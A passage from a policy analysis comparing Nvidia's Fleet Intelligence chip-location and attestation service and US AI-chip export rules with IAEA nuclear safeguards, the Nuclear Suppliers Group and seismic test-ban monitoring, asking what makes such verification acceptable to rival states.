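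CSET also thinks the limits of location checks have received too little attention. According to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), even in the best conditions a timing system could hardly locate a chip to within less than about 20 km. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in only a fifth of a millisecond, so small delays matter. An error of 20 km is acceptable to an auditor looking for chips in China, and it is usually small enough to tell one country from another. But it can be too large to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or in the Malaysian state of Johor, which has many data centres and lies about a kilometre away across a narrow strait.

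The other limits are harder to work around. A chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet sends no reply. A reply from the right building does not show whether the authorised company or another customer is using the chip.

Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence partly as an inventory tool, a type of method that failed CSET's test. If its audits rely on signal timing, however, the service could belong to the category CSET favours. Nobody outside Nvidia can tell which category applies without knowing how the audits work.

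CSET also recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia runs the Fleet Intelligence servers itself, although it sells the chips and has little commercial reason to discover that its customers are smuggling them. CSET's recommendation would address this conflict of interest for the United States, but it would not reassure Beijing, because an operator certified by the agency that enforces the export controls is not neutral.

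### What an auditor can read

Nvidia says it released the agent's source code for "auditability", which is a fair claim about the agent. A customer can read the code and save a sample of the agent's output locally to see what it collects. That is good evidence against a hidden command in the agent, but an outsider can check much less of the rest of the system.

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What an outside auditor can check |
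|---|---|---|
| Agent on the server | The customer installs it and Nvidia writes it | The source code and a sample of the output |
| Cloud service | Nvidia | The reports it produces, but not how Nvidia stores or shares the data |
| Attestation service and reference values | Nvidia | Whether a chip passed, but not whether the approved firmware is harmless |
| Signing keys | Nvidia, with a separate secret key in each chip | Very little, because the private keys must stay secret |
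| Legal duties | The US government | Published rules, but not confidential requests or future orders |

Attestation confirms that the firmware is the version Nvidia approved, which does not reassure a buyer who distrusts that version. An owner who replaced the firmware to remove an unwanted function would fail the check. Two states using attestation to verify an agreement would both need to examine and accept the reference values, and Fleet Intelligence has no arrangement for this.

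The data a monitoring tool exposes can also matter more than its code. In October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, said it had found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava identified them through a separate Nvidia monitoring tool that operators install for their own use. People outside the data centre can often reach this tool, sometimes without a password. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, but it had learned from ordinary health monitoring, without a backdoor, that a Chinese state company was running chips it was not supposed to have.

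Fleet Intelligence draws on the same family of Nvidia monitoring software. The Lava case shows why a government might regard a list of chips and their workloads as sensitive even when it trusts the program that compiled the list. It does not show that Fleet Intelligence leaks data, since the agent sends its readings to Nvidia and does not leave them open on the network.

### How the optional tool became a requirement

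In early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly asking computing providers in Southeast Asia to join its Fleet Intelligence service if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The service otherwise remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it. Providers could refuse to join, but they would have a harder time getting hardware.

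On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its new rule. It required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that buyers there would pass them on, Global Times reported from a Reuters story. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese AI companies had 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. The provisions on remote access took effect on 19 November, according to TecnoAndroid.

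Nvidia made the announcement on 30 November, while lawmakers were examining whether it had done enough to keep its chips out of China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. The new requirement covers cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing, known as "neoclouds". In a press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls*, Nvidia said the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It also said it would continue checking customers' sites after delivery, apply the remote-access rules worldwide and support a law giving those rules a firmer basis.

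Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has also not given a starting date.

The tool also fits the November rule poorly, because much of the rule concerns who rents computing power, and a location check shows only where the chip is. A data centre in Malaysia could pass every location check while renting its chips to a company in Beijing. Identifying that customer would require contracts, payment records or account data.

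Nvidia said in November that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A month earlier, a company spokesperson had put the number of its GPUs in approved countries at "tens of millions", so the service reached about 1% of them at most. Most of the operators using it had presumably joined by choice, since it is free and helps them find failing hardware. But they are cloud companies and other commercial customers, so their acceptance is little evidence that a rival state would accept the same arrangement.

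### What a rival may fairly infer

A Chinese official who compared Nvidia's announcements of December 2025 and November 2026 could reasonably conclude that "opt-in" had always described the company's terms rather than the software itself. An expert who read the agent's code on 29 November could not have predicted the next day's change. The code shows what the agent collects, but Nvidia decides who must run it, and pressure from Washington affects those decisions.

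The official could also note that Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act when Nvidia imposed the requirement, so limits written into that bill would not have determined what the company might do on its own. Nvidia controls the supply of chips that many cloud providers cannot easily replace, which gives it considerable power over customers even without a kill switch.

The evidence does not show that Nvidia planned the change secretly in 2025. In December 2025, TRT World had already described the location feature as a way to prevent smuggling, citing people familiar with the technology, although Nvidia's announcement mentioned only managing data centres. The requirement also does not show that the chips contain a kill switch, or that China's internet regulator was right in July 2025 to suspect a backdoor in the H20. The agent still cannot change a machine's settings.

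Nvidia's defenders can reasonably reply that the company announced the requirement publicly, named the kind of buyer it covers and said what the audits are for. Providers can look for another supplier if they object, and complying gives them a way to show they have not diverted their chips. IAPS argues that better tracking could reduce the need for bans on whole countries, which would also benefit honest buyers. It would have been far worse for Nvidia to quietly pass the data to the Commerce Department while calling the service a maintenance tool.

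This reply answers the charge of deceit well but is less convincing about control, because the affected providers could not block the change and many would struggle to find comparable chips elsewhere. Chinese companies had even less say. The requirement falls on providers abroad, but some of them rent computing to Chinese AI firms, so an audit may gather information about the machines those firms use without asking them.

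Besides the source code, a rival considering a similar tool for verification would therefore need an agreement on who receives the data and how they may use it, with neither Nvidia nor Washington able to change the terms alone. It would probably also want someone else to run the server.

### Foster's account and his licensing bill

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that they could meet the bill's anti-smuggling requirements. Infobae's Spanish account of the interview gives their answer as roughly "yes, of course we can do it". Foster added that they never put anything in writing. He also said he had not asked why Nvidia did not adopt tracking voluntarily if it was technically possible.

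Nvidia did not comment on Foster's account, which comes from one participant with a bill to promote. It is still plausible, because the company had confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, though it declined to say whether this would help against smuggling. His account is harder to reconcile with the position of Nvidia's trade association, which had called the bill's requirements potentially infeasible. But the association may have been thinking of the whole industry, including firms without Nvidia's software, and a confident remark in a meeting does not show that the engineering has been worked out.

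The operating-licence bill that Foster plans for 2027 would go well beyond locating chips. In May 2025 he proposed a similar measure, preventing chips from starting without the proper export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The article called this much harder technically than finding a chip's location. Foster said then that the details would need discussion with chip makers.

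The proposal would change what happens after a failed check. At present, a GPU that fails attestation in Fleet Intelligence is flagged on the customer's dashboard but keeps running. Under a licensing law, a chip without a valid licence would not run. The published agent only reads data and could not enforce this, so the licence check would probably have to sit in the chip's firmware or hardware. Nvidia could add such a lock without changing or closing the agent's code, and reading that code would not reveal it.

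The plan comes from one congressman and may never become law. But a data-centre chip bought in 2026 may well still be in use when Congress considers the bill. If Nvidia can add the check through a firmware update, a buyer would have to consider whether a future law could apply to chips it already owns.

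## Nuclear supply conditions: IAEA safeguards and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The one-way transparency that Yao and Li complain about has a long history in the nuclear trade. In the 1950s the United States began selling reactors and fuel abroad on condition that it could inspect their use, while no foreigner inspected American plants. In the 1960s it handed these inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. In December 1967 the United States offered to let the IAEA inspect its own civilian plants as well.

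The IAEA's *safeguards* are the records, reports and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material meant for peaceful purposes does not end up in weapons. Nearly every country has accepted them, although they began as one exporter's terms of sale. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) after India's nuclear test of 1974. Although the NSG has published its rules since 1978, it has won less acceptance from its critics.

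### American terms of sale become international rules

Under President Truman, the United States followed a nuclear policy that the Arms Control Association describes as technology denial and secrecy. President Eisenhower changed course in December 1953 by proposing an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Safeguards therefore came with a decision to export nuclear technology. Their political origin was less hostile than that of a location check meant to keep chips out of China. It was closer to the bargain CNAS suggested, in which chip mechanisms could let Washington relax controls on lower-risk buyers.

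Safeguards were originally meant to be reciprocal. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, traces the first public proposal to November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic atomic science once "acceptable, reciprocal" safeguards had been devised. The agreements Washington signed with its customers in the 1950s left out reciprocity.

In early 1956 twelve countries met in Washington to draft the IAEA's founding Statute. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the United States proposed inspection powers modelled on those in its own agreements with buyers, and most of its text survived. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and then worked for the Agency for over twenty years. His book is an anniversary history, but it frankly reports that several developing countries likened the proposed safeguards to neo-colonialism.

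In 1961 the Agency's Board of Governors, its executive body, adopted detailed rules for inspectors. Many governments were shocked at the idea of letting foreigners into their most advanced laboratories, so the rules gave the inspected state a good deal of protection:

| What the Agency could do | What limited it |
|---|---|
| Examine the design of a plant | It could look only for military uses, unsafe features and obstacles to inspection |
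| Send inspectors with access "at all times" to places, data and people | The state approved each inspector, normally had a week's notice, chose the routes and could send its own officials along |
| Report a violation to all member states and the UN Security Council | The state learned the result of each inspection and could dispute it before the Board |
| Require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with the Agency | The state could keep what it needed for reactors it was running or building |

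States still have the right to reject individual inspectors, as Iran has done in its recent dispute with the IAEA. The supplier held the main power over a plant after it was built, because many buyers depended on the United States for fuel.

### What India and the Soviet Union objected to

India led the opposition. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, argued that the rule on surplus plutonium would let the Board, "23 gentlemen in Vienna", dominate every country that accepted the Agency's help. India also opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in its own reactor, because they would favour countries that did not need to import uranium.

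India's most far-reaching objection was that safeguards would never end. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel another reactor and so produce more plutonium. Under the American draft, safeguards would follow the material through each generation, so a country like India that used the Agency's help to start its nuclear programme would always be subject to inspection.

These complaints were about unequal treatment, not secrecy. India knew what the rules said because it was one of the twelve countries drafting them. *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a study based on archives in several countries, reports that developing countries argued the Agency should not discriminate or institutionalise "atomic colonialism". The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* describes a fear that safeguards would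 divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". Publishing the inspection manual would not have addressed that fear.

At first the Soviet Union sided with India, backing its proposal in June 1958 to postpone creating a safeguards division. The Board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. By the early 1960s Soviet officials were describing safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists had designed to throttle the nuclear progress of developing countries.

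Moscow also gained little from helping the IAEA because the Agency's inspectors would not reach West Germany, whose nuclear industry worried Moscow most. In 1958 the United States negotiated an agreement that let EURATOM, the European Community's atomic agency, inspect nuclear plants in its own member states. This kept the IAEA out of most of Western Europe for almost twenty years.

The Board approved its first set of safeguards on 31 January 1961 over Indian and Soviet opposition. These safeguards covered only reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, which in practice meant research reactors.

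### What changed their minds

In February 1963 the Board agreed, without a dissenting vote, to extend safeguards to reactors of any size. India did not object this time, and Fischer suggests that this may be because Canada and the United States were then selling it power reactors. India still seems to have thought safeguards unfair, since it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made them general.

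The Soviet reversal came that June and was more dramatic. The Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, told a startled Board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the Agency's most important task. Fischer suggests that improved relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis may have contributed. So may the Soviet Union's experience of helping China towards a bomb and then quarrelling with it, which had shown what unsafeguarded assistance could lead to. But he has no doubt that the underlying cause was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme.

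Moscow came to support an American-designed system once it saw that the system might be useful against a country it feared, and the evidence fits that explanation well. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities if West Germany would do the same. Greater openness cannot account for the change in Moscow's position, because the Soviet Union had sat on the Board throughout and had seen every draft. The rules had not become gentler either, since the main revision had extended them to larger plants.

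This suggests that a rival can set aside a mechanism's origin if it badly wants the information the mechanism would provide, which is encouraging for people who hope that China might one day accept chip mechanisms for verification. But China would need to want assurance about American AI laboratories as much as Moscow wanted assurance about German reactors, and the chip mechanisms now before Congress would give it no information about those laboratories.

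### Why buyers gave up American inspectors

As the IAEA's system took shape, Washington decided to insist that the agency take over inspections under new and amended U.S. agreements, except those with EURATOM. According to Fischer, all the affected buyers except Japan at first objected strenuously, though someone who believes in neutral certification would expect them to welcome the change.

The buyers preferred American inspectors, with whom they were on friendly terms, to IAEA inspectors, who were strangers and might come from hostile countries. These buyers were mostly America's friends, so their preference does not show how a rival would feel. But an international inspectorate has to draw its staff from many countries, and a government that trusts the supplier may find the neutral body more threatening. Similarly, a data centre in Japan or Britain might rather answer to Nvidia than to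 an international agency with Chinese and Russian staff.

Many American supply agreements were coming up for amendment, and the buyers still needed American nuclear material. Fischer writes that this gave the United States enough leverage to make them accept IAEA safeguards, "however reluctantly". Japan, by contrast, was willing, and in September 1963 it placed its American-supplied plants under safeguards, including two large reactors and 11 smaller installations. By mid-1970 the Board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors.

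In most of these cases, states accepted safeguards to get access to technology, so their acceptance is weak evidence of trust. It is also a limited guide to how China would respond, because China has its own chip makers. A supplier can impose an inspector on a customer that has no other source. The United States had that leverage over its reactor customers in 1963, but it has less over Chinese chip buyers now.

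### The American offer of 1967

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, formalized the inequality by requiring countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, while placing no such duty on countries that already had the weapons. This time rich industrial countries complained too. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community feared that inspections would disrupt their plants and expose trade secrets, while their American competitors would not face them. By late 1967 the issue had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

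On 2 December 1967 President Johnson said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance" once safeguards applied under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

The promise then had to become a working agreement, which took 13 years. It entered into force in December 1980 and divided control as follows:

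- The United States decides which plants are eligible and gives the Agency a list.
- It can remove a plant from the list if the plant takes on work of direct national security significance, and it can move nuclear material out of a listed plant.
- The Agency alone chooses which listed plants to inspect.
- In those plants it must use the same procedures it uses in similar plants in countries without nuclear weapons.

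The first American list had more than 200 plants, from which the IAEA chose two commercial reactors and a reactor fuel factory in early 1981. Until 1988, it moved on to a different fuel factory and two different reactors about every two years.

The Agency chose so few plants mainly because of cost. The United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as there were plants in all the countries without nuclear weapons, so inspecting every eligible plant would have doubled the Agency's safeguards budget. During talks in Vienna in 1970 and 1971, Australia proposed that the Agency fully inspect only plants of advanced design or plants that mattered to international competition, because exempting those would give American firms an advantage. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the idea.

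Some of the inspections that followed were intrusive. Between 1983 and 1985 the Agency applied safeguards at a gas centrifuge plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, built to enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. Inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. This was a real concession because few industrial sites were more sensitive.

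### Did the offer answer the charge of discrimination?

The offer answered the commercial complaint fairly well. The State Department bureau calls the American and British offers "instrumental" in winning over the key industrial countries, and notes that West Germany and Japan stressed their importance in public. The bureau has an interest in praising its own government's offer, but West Germany and Japan had little reason to exaggerate. The promise seems to have mattered more than the inspections themselves, because both countries ratified the treaty several years before the Agency inspected any plant under the American agreement.

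President Carter went further when he sought the Senate's approval, writing that American willingness to accept the same safeguards was "tangible evidence of our belief that the NPT does not discriminate". That is hard to accept, because the obligations differ. A country without nuclear weapons has a binding duty to declare all its nuclear material, and the Agency can report it to the Security Council if it breaks the rules, while the United States can remove a plant from the list of those it opens to safeguards.

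The inspections also serve different purposes. In Japan they help show that the country is keeping its promise not to build a bomb. The United States made no such promise, so a clean report on an American fuel factory shows only that nobody has improperly withdrawn material from it. The stated purpose of the American agreement is instead to show other countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

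Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) follows the complaint over the next four decades. All five nuclear-weapon states that joined the treaty eventually made voluntary agreements of this kind, but none gives the Agency nearly as much access as it has elsewhere. In the 1990s the Agency calculated that inspecting every civilian plant in those states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. A treaty conference still called for wider inspections there in 2010, and in 2013 a member of the Board urged the nuclear-weapon states to open more of their enrichment and reprocessing plants.

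Arms Control Wonk doubts that opening more plants to inspection would win much goodwill, because most countries without nuclear weapons care more about disarmament than about who gets inspected. On that view, Johnson's offer addressed the complaint of countries with large nuclear industries but not the deeper grievance over disarmament. Reciprocal inspections could not make the treaty equal, because it allowed some states to have nuclear weapons and forbade them to the rest.

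An AI agreement could do better. If the United States and China accepted the same limit on training large AI systems, inspections of American data centres would check whether the United States was keeping a promise it had made. But Washington would have to give up the power to decide which data centres were on the list, because a limit on computing means little if either party can remove a site when inspectors take an interest in it.

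### The terms that Europe and Japan obtained

Even after Johnson's offer, Japan and EURATOM's five members without nuclear weapons, which included West Germany and Italy, refused to ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what inspections they would face. They then bargained over who would do the inspecting.

The calculation at the centre of an inspection is simple. Inspectors divide a plant into areas and work out how much material is missing from each:

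*unaccounted for* = *opening stock* + *receipts* − *shipments* − *closing stock*

The amount unaccounted for is rarely zero, because no one can measure liquids, powders and gases perfectly. In 1967, ten of the Agency's inspectors tested the method at a plant in West Valley, New York, that reprocessed used reactor fuel. The amount unaccounted for was less than 0.3% (about 30 kg) of the ten tons that went through. That is tolerable for low-enriched uranium, but the same percentage in a large plutonium plant would be alarming, so it matters a great deal who takes the measurements.

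EURATOM wanted to apply the safeguards itself and have the Agency make only spot checks. Japan proposed that the Agency check how Japan's national accounting system worked, without verifying the system's findings. The United States and the Soviet Union, by then on the same side, insisted that the Agency make its own "independent measurements and observations", and they prevailed.

In return, the industrial countries won an agreement that routine inspections would take place only at agreed "strategic points" in each plant. EURATOM would also keep its own inspectors, who would spend more time in each plant than the Agency's, and the two bodies would coordinate their work. Japan obtained a similar arrangement on condition that it built a national inspection system as effective and independent as EURATOM's. The Agency maintained that these special terms had a purely technical basis, a claim Fischer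 calls "a convenient fiction". The terms were granted to secure ratification, which followed in May 1975 for the five EURATOM countries and in June 1976 for Japan.

These terms are a useful model for chips. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia alone decides whether a chip passes. Under a system modeled on EURATOM, a Chinese body would measure Chinese chips, an American body would measure American chips, and an international body would take enough measurements of its own to detect cheating by either. This would cost more and involve more people, but neither rival would have to trust the other's measurements. In the nuclear case, this arrangement satisfied Japan, whose main concern had been getting worse terms than the Europeans.

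### The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes its rules

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and said its purpose was peaceful. For exporters, the test "demonstrated that nuclear technology transferred for peaceful purposes could be misused", according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* The exporters began meeting in London to agree on what to demand of buyers, and became known as the London Club. It included exporters inside and outside the NPT, and buyers had no say in the terms.

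The London meetings coincided with several disputed sales. France had agreed to supply South Korea and Pakistan with plants for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and West Germany had agreed to supply Brazil with reactors and with reprocessing and enrichment technology. The IAEA drew up safeguards agreements with all three buyers, with new provisions to keep them from using the technology to make weapons. The United States still pressed to stop the sales. South Korea cancelled its contract, and France cancelled Pakistan's after handing over the blueprints, but Brazil and West Germany went ahead with theirs.

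The French sales showed that accepting inspectors did not entitle a country to the technology, since a supplier could approve the inspections and still change its mind about selling. Chinese chip buyers have a similar worry, because nothing in the Chip Security Act obliges the United States to sell to a customer whose chips pass every location check.

The exporters published their guidelines in 1978 as IAEA document INFCIRC/254. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, members did not meet regularly again until 1991. In 1992 they added a second part to the guidelines, covering goods with both nuclear and other uses.

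In 1997 Australia sent the IAEA a paper on behalf of the group's members, titled *The Nuclear Suppliers Group: Its Origins, Role and Activities*, which gave the background to both parts of the guidelines. The IAEA circulated it to all its member states as INFCIRC/539 (IAEA, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Australia*, 1997). The group has kept the paper up to date, and the IAEA published the eighth revision in July 2022. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the paper's purpose as outreach and transparency.

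Anyone can now look up which goods require safeguards, so importers can plan purchases without guessing at secret rules. But publication by the IAEA can give the misleading impression that a neutral body has approved the rules. The Agency circulates them at the exporters' request and does not certify that they are fair or that exporters apply them evenly. Each exporting government makes its own licensing decisions, and a refused buyer cannot check the judgement behind a refusal even though the rules are public.

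### India's exception

India opposed safeguards in the 1950s, its 1974 nuclear test prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it has never joined the NPT. The group's members nevertheless made an exception that lets them sell India nuclear goods for civilian use, although India keeps a weapons programme that nobody inspects.

*Full Text of the India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement (2008)* sets out the inspections India accepted at its civilian plants in return for access to foreign reactors and fuel. Its opening lines refer to India's "growing energy needs" and its "sovereign and inalienable right" to nuclear research. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines had been public for thirty years, but India agreed to such inspections only when they came with this access and left its military plants alone.

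The exception did not make India a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India and Pakistan have both applied, and the group has rejected them each time because they are outside the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. India therefore has much of the trade it wanted but no say in the rules, and access to that trade explains its cooperation much better than membership does. The exception made published rules look less fair to countries that had given up nuclear weapons and accepted full inspections, since India had done neither and could now buy on similar terms.

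### China's resolution of 2021

Joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group does not always turn critics into supporters. China is a member, yet in 2021 it took a complaint about access to peaceful technology to the United Nations. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved China's resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 2021).

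In the resolution, the Assembly urged states to take "concrete measures" to promote cooperation "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations". It also asked for a report, which the United Nations published in 2022 with replies from governments on both sides of the argument, including the United States, Britain and Venezuela. The Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution on 7 December 2022.

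The vote is only a rough measure of opinion about the NSG. The resolution cites the treaties on biological and chemical weapons as well as the NPT, so a government could support it because of a grievance about vaccines or chemicals. Some governments may have voted with or against China for reasons unrelated to exports. The 78 votes came from about 40% of the Assembly's 193 members, which is a sign of persistent discontent more than a general revolt.

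China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names 27 sponsors in *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021). Many were developing countries, including Algeria, Cuba, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, a group that has complained about access to nuclear technology since the IAEA was founded. Pakistan, which had failed to get into the NSG, was also a sponsor. So was Kazakhstan, an NSG member that in 2019 had sent the IAEA a revised version of the group's explanatory paper on behalf of all the members (IAEA, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan*, 2019).

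Kazakhstan is very unlikely to have misunderstood rules that it had helped to explain. Its sponsorship, like China's, makes more sense if membership gives a country influence over one set of export rules while it still wants looser rules elsewhere. China can help decide which nuclear goods need safeguards and still object when other exporters restrict what it or its friends may buy.

By 2021 the guidelines had been public for 43 years and the explanatory paper for 24. Critics mainly complained that exporters were withholding technology they wanted, and a better explanation of the rules did not give them more of it. Still, criticism may have been worse without the two documents, as defenders of the group can argue. India, which had already obtained its exception, was not among the 27 sponsors, but its absence is weak evidence that it was satisfied.

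## Seismic monitoring: from American test detection to a treaty network

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country that sets it off, so a seismometer, an instrument that records ground motion, can detect it from across a border. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can enter a plant only if its government lets them in. In the 1960s the US Defense Department funded research to improve seismic detection because it wanted to know when the Soviet Union was testing bombs. A treaty network with stations in both the United States and Russia now uses the method, and in 2026 Washington cited a recording from that network to accuse China of a secret test.

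Seismic monitoring had an adversarial origin, but a milder one than the chip mechanisms. The Pentagon wanted to watch Soviet nuclear tests, and better seismometers did not deny Moscow any technology.

### Vela Uniform and its standard seismographs

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The nuclear powers kept testing underground (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). Anyone who wanted to ban those tests too needed a way to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

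An American panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner had already studied the problem, and its report became the basis of Vela Uniform, a research programme run by the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The panel recommended putting identical seismographs with accurate clocks at 100 to 200 existing stations. Observatories then used many kinds of seismograph, which recorded the same wave differently. Identical instruments would let researchers compare a wave's size in Chile with its size in Japan, and accurate clocks would help them locate its source.

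The resulting World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network had about 115 stations at its peak in the early 1970s, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*. The Pentagon intended it to supply data for basic research, not to monitor test sites. Scientists anywhere could get copies of the records, which helped geologists work out how the plates of the Earth's crust move. A public data set from the US Geological Survey (USGS) holds scans of about 3.7 million daily records from 1962 to 1978, or about 5% of the archive, including records of 156 nuclear explosions.

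Almost all the stations were in non-communist countries. The Soviet Union did not join despite the open data, but this is only mild evidence against the transparency argument because Washington had not designed the network to win Soviet participation. A modern American-led successor has more than 150 stations, and the test-ban treaty's organisation is one of its partners, according to USGS's *Global Seismographic Network*.

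### Rival governments practise exchanging data

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool seismic data. Governments on both sides of the Cold War nominated its members. The group ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. In the first trial, countries mainly exchanged measurements taken from their own recordings, such as wave arrival times. The later trials moved towards exchanging the recordings themselves. In the third, countries sent continuous data to an experimental centre in the United States, which served as a prototype for the treaty's own data centre.

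If a government shares only its seismic measurements, others have to trust its reading of the data, but if it shares the recordings, they can repeat the measurements. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is closer to sharing only the measurements, because Nvidia decides whether a chip's firmware passes.

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that American seismologists could set up instruments near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had paused its testing, so the instruments recorded earthquakes and background noise. These recordings still showed how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock.

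The rock mattered because of a dispute over cheating. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but under President Reagan it was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over whether the Soviet Union was breaking it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y* (its energy, in kilotons of TNT) from its magnitude *m*:

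*m* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *Y*

The value of *a* depends on the rock beneath the test site. Waves lose more energy beneath the American site in Nevada than beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk. If *b* is 0.75 and an analyst applies a Nevada value of *a* that is 0.3 too low for Semipalatinsk, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal 100-kiloton test would look like an illegal 250-kiloton one. The two governments could therefore agree on the recording and the magnitude but disagree about whether the test broke the treaty.

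The two governments addressed the problem in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each side let the other bring equipment to one of its nuclear tests, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September, and measure the yield from close by. This was an unusual concession by both sides, and it was reciprocal from the start. It gave them explosions of agreed size against which to check their seismic estimates. The treaty entered into force two years later, partly because of the experiment and partly because relations between Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had improved.

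### The treaty and its monitoring system

Formal talks on banning all nuclear tests began in January 1994. The Geneva conference required consensus but did not reach it, partly because of India, which had opposed IAEA safeguards early on. The UN General Assembly approved the text instead, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996.

By November 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It will enter into force only when all 44 listed states with nuclear capabilities have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

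The treaty's International Monitoring System works anyway. Its organisation in Vienna, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), is still a preparatory body, but more than 90% of the planned 337 facilities are in place. Those planned facilities are 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. Some stations detect waves in the ground, others detect sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive material.

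Host countries, or institutions they choose, usually run the stations. The University of Alaska Fairbanks runs 22, including one in Antarctica that the CTBTO certified on 5 October 2026, about seven months after the station began sending data. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, told Kommersant that Russia runs the 32 facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna. The CTBTO certified the last Russian station in December 2023, shortly after Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty.

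For a seismic signal, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The station records the motion of the ground continuously, adds a digital signature to the data and sends them to Vienna. The signature works like the one on a chip's attestation and exposes any change made to the data along the way.
2. Software divides the average strength of the signal over a short window by its average over a longer one. If the ratio passes a threshold, the software notes that a wave may have arrived.
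3. A second program searches for a single place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations.
4. Human analysts correct the results, add events the software missed and publish a bulletin.
5. Member states receive the recordings as well as the bulletin.

Many seismic stations are arrays of several sensors spread over a few kilometres. Adding up the signals from *n* sensors improves the ratio of signal to random noise by a factor of up to the square root of *n*, so 16 sensors give a gain of up to four. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, notes that the real gain is smaller. He also writes that the planned network's 50 main seismic stations are spread so that at least three lie within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 km, of any point on the continents.

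A signature shows only that the data have not changed since the station signed them. A dishonest host could in principle feed the sensor a false signal before that point, but a large explosion would also appear at stations in other countries, whose records would not match the host's. This reduces the need to trust the host. A chip's report on its own firmware cannot be checked against independent records in this way.

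### Agreeing on a recording, disagreeing about its cause

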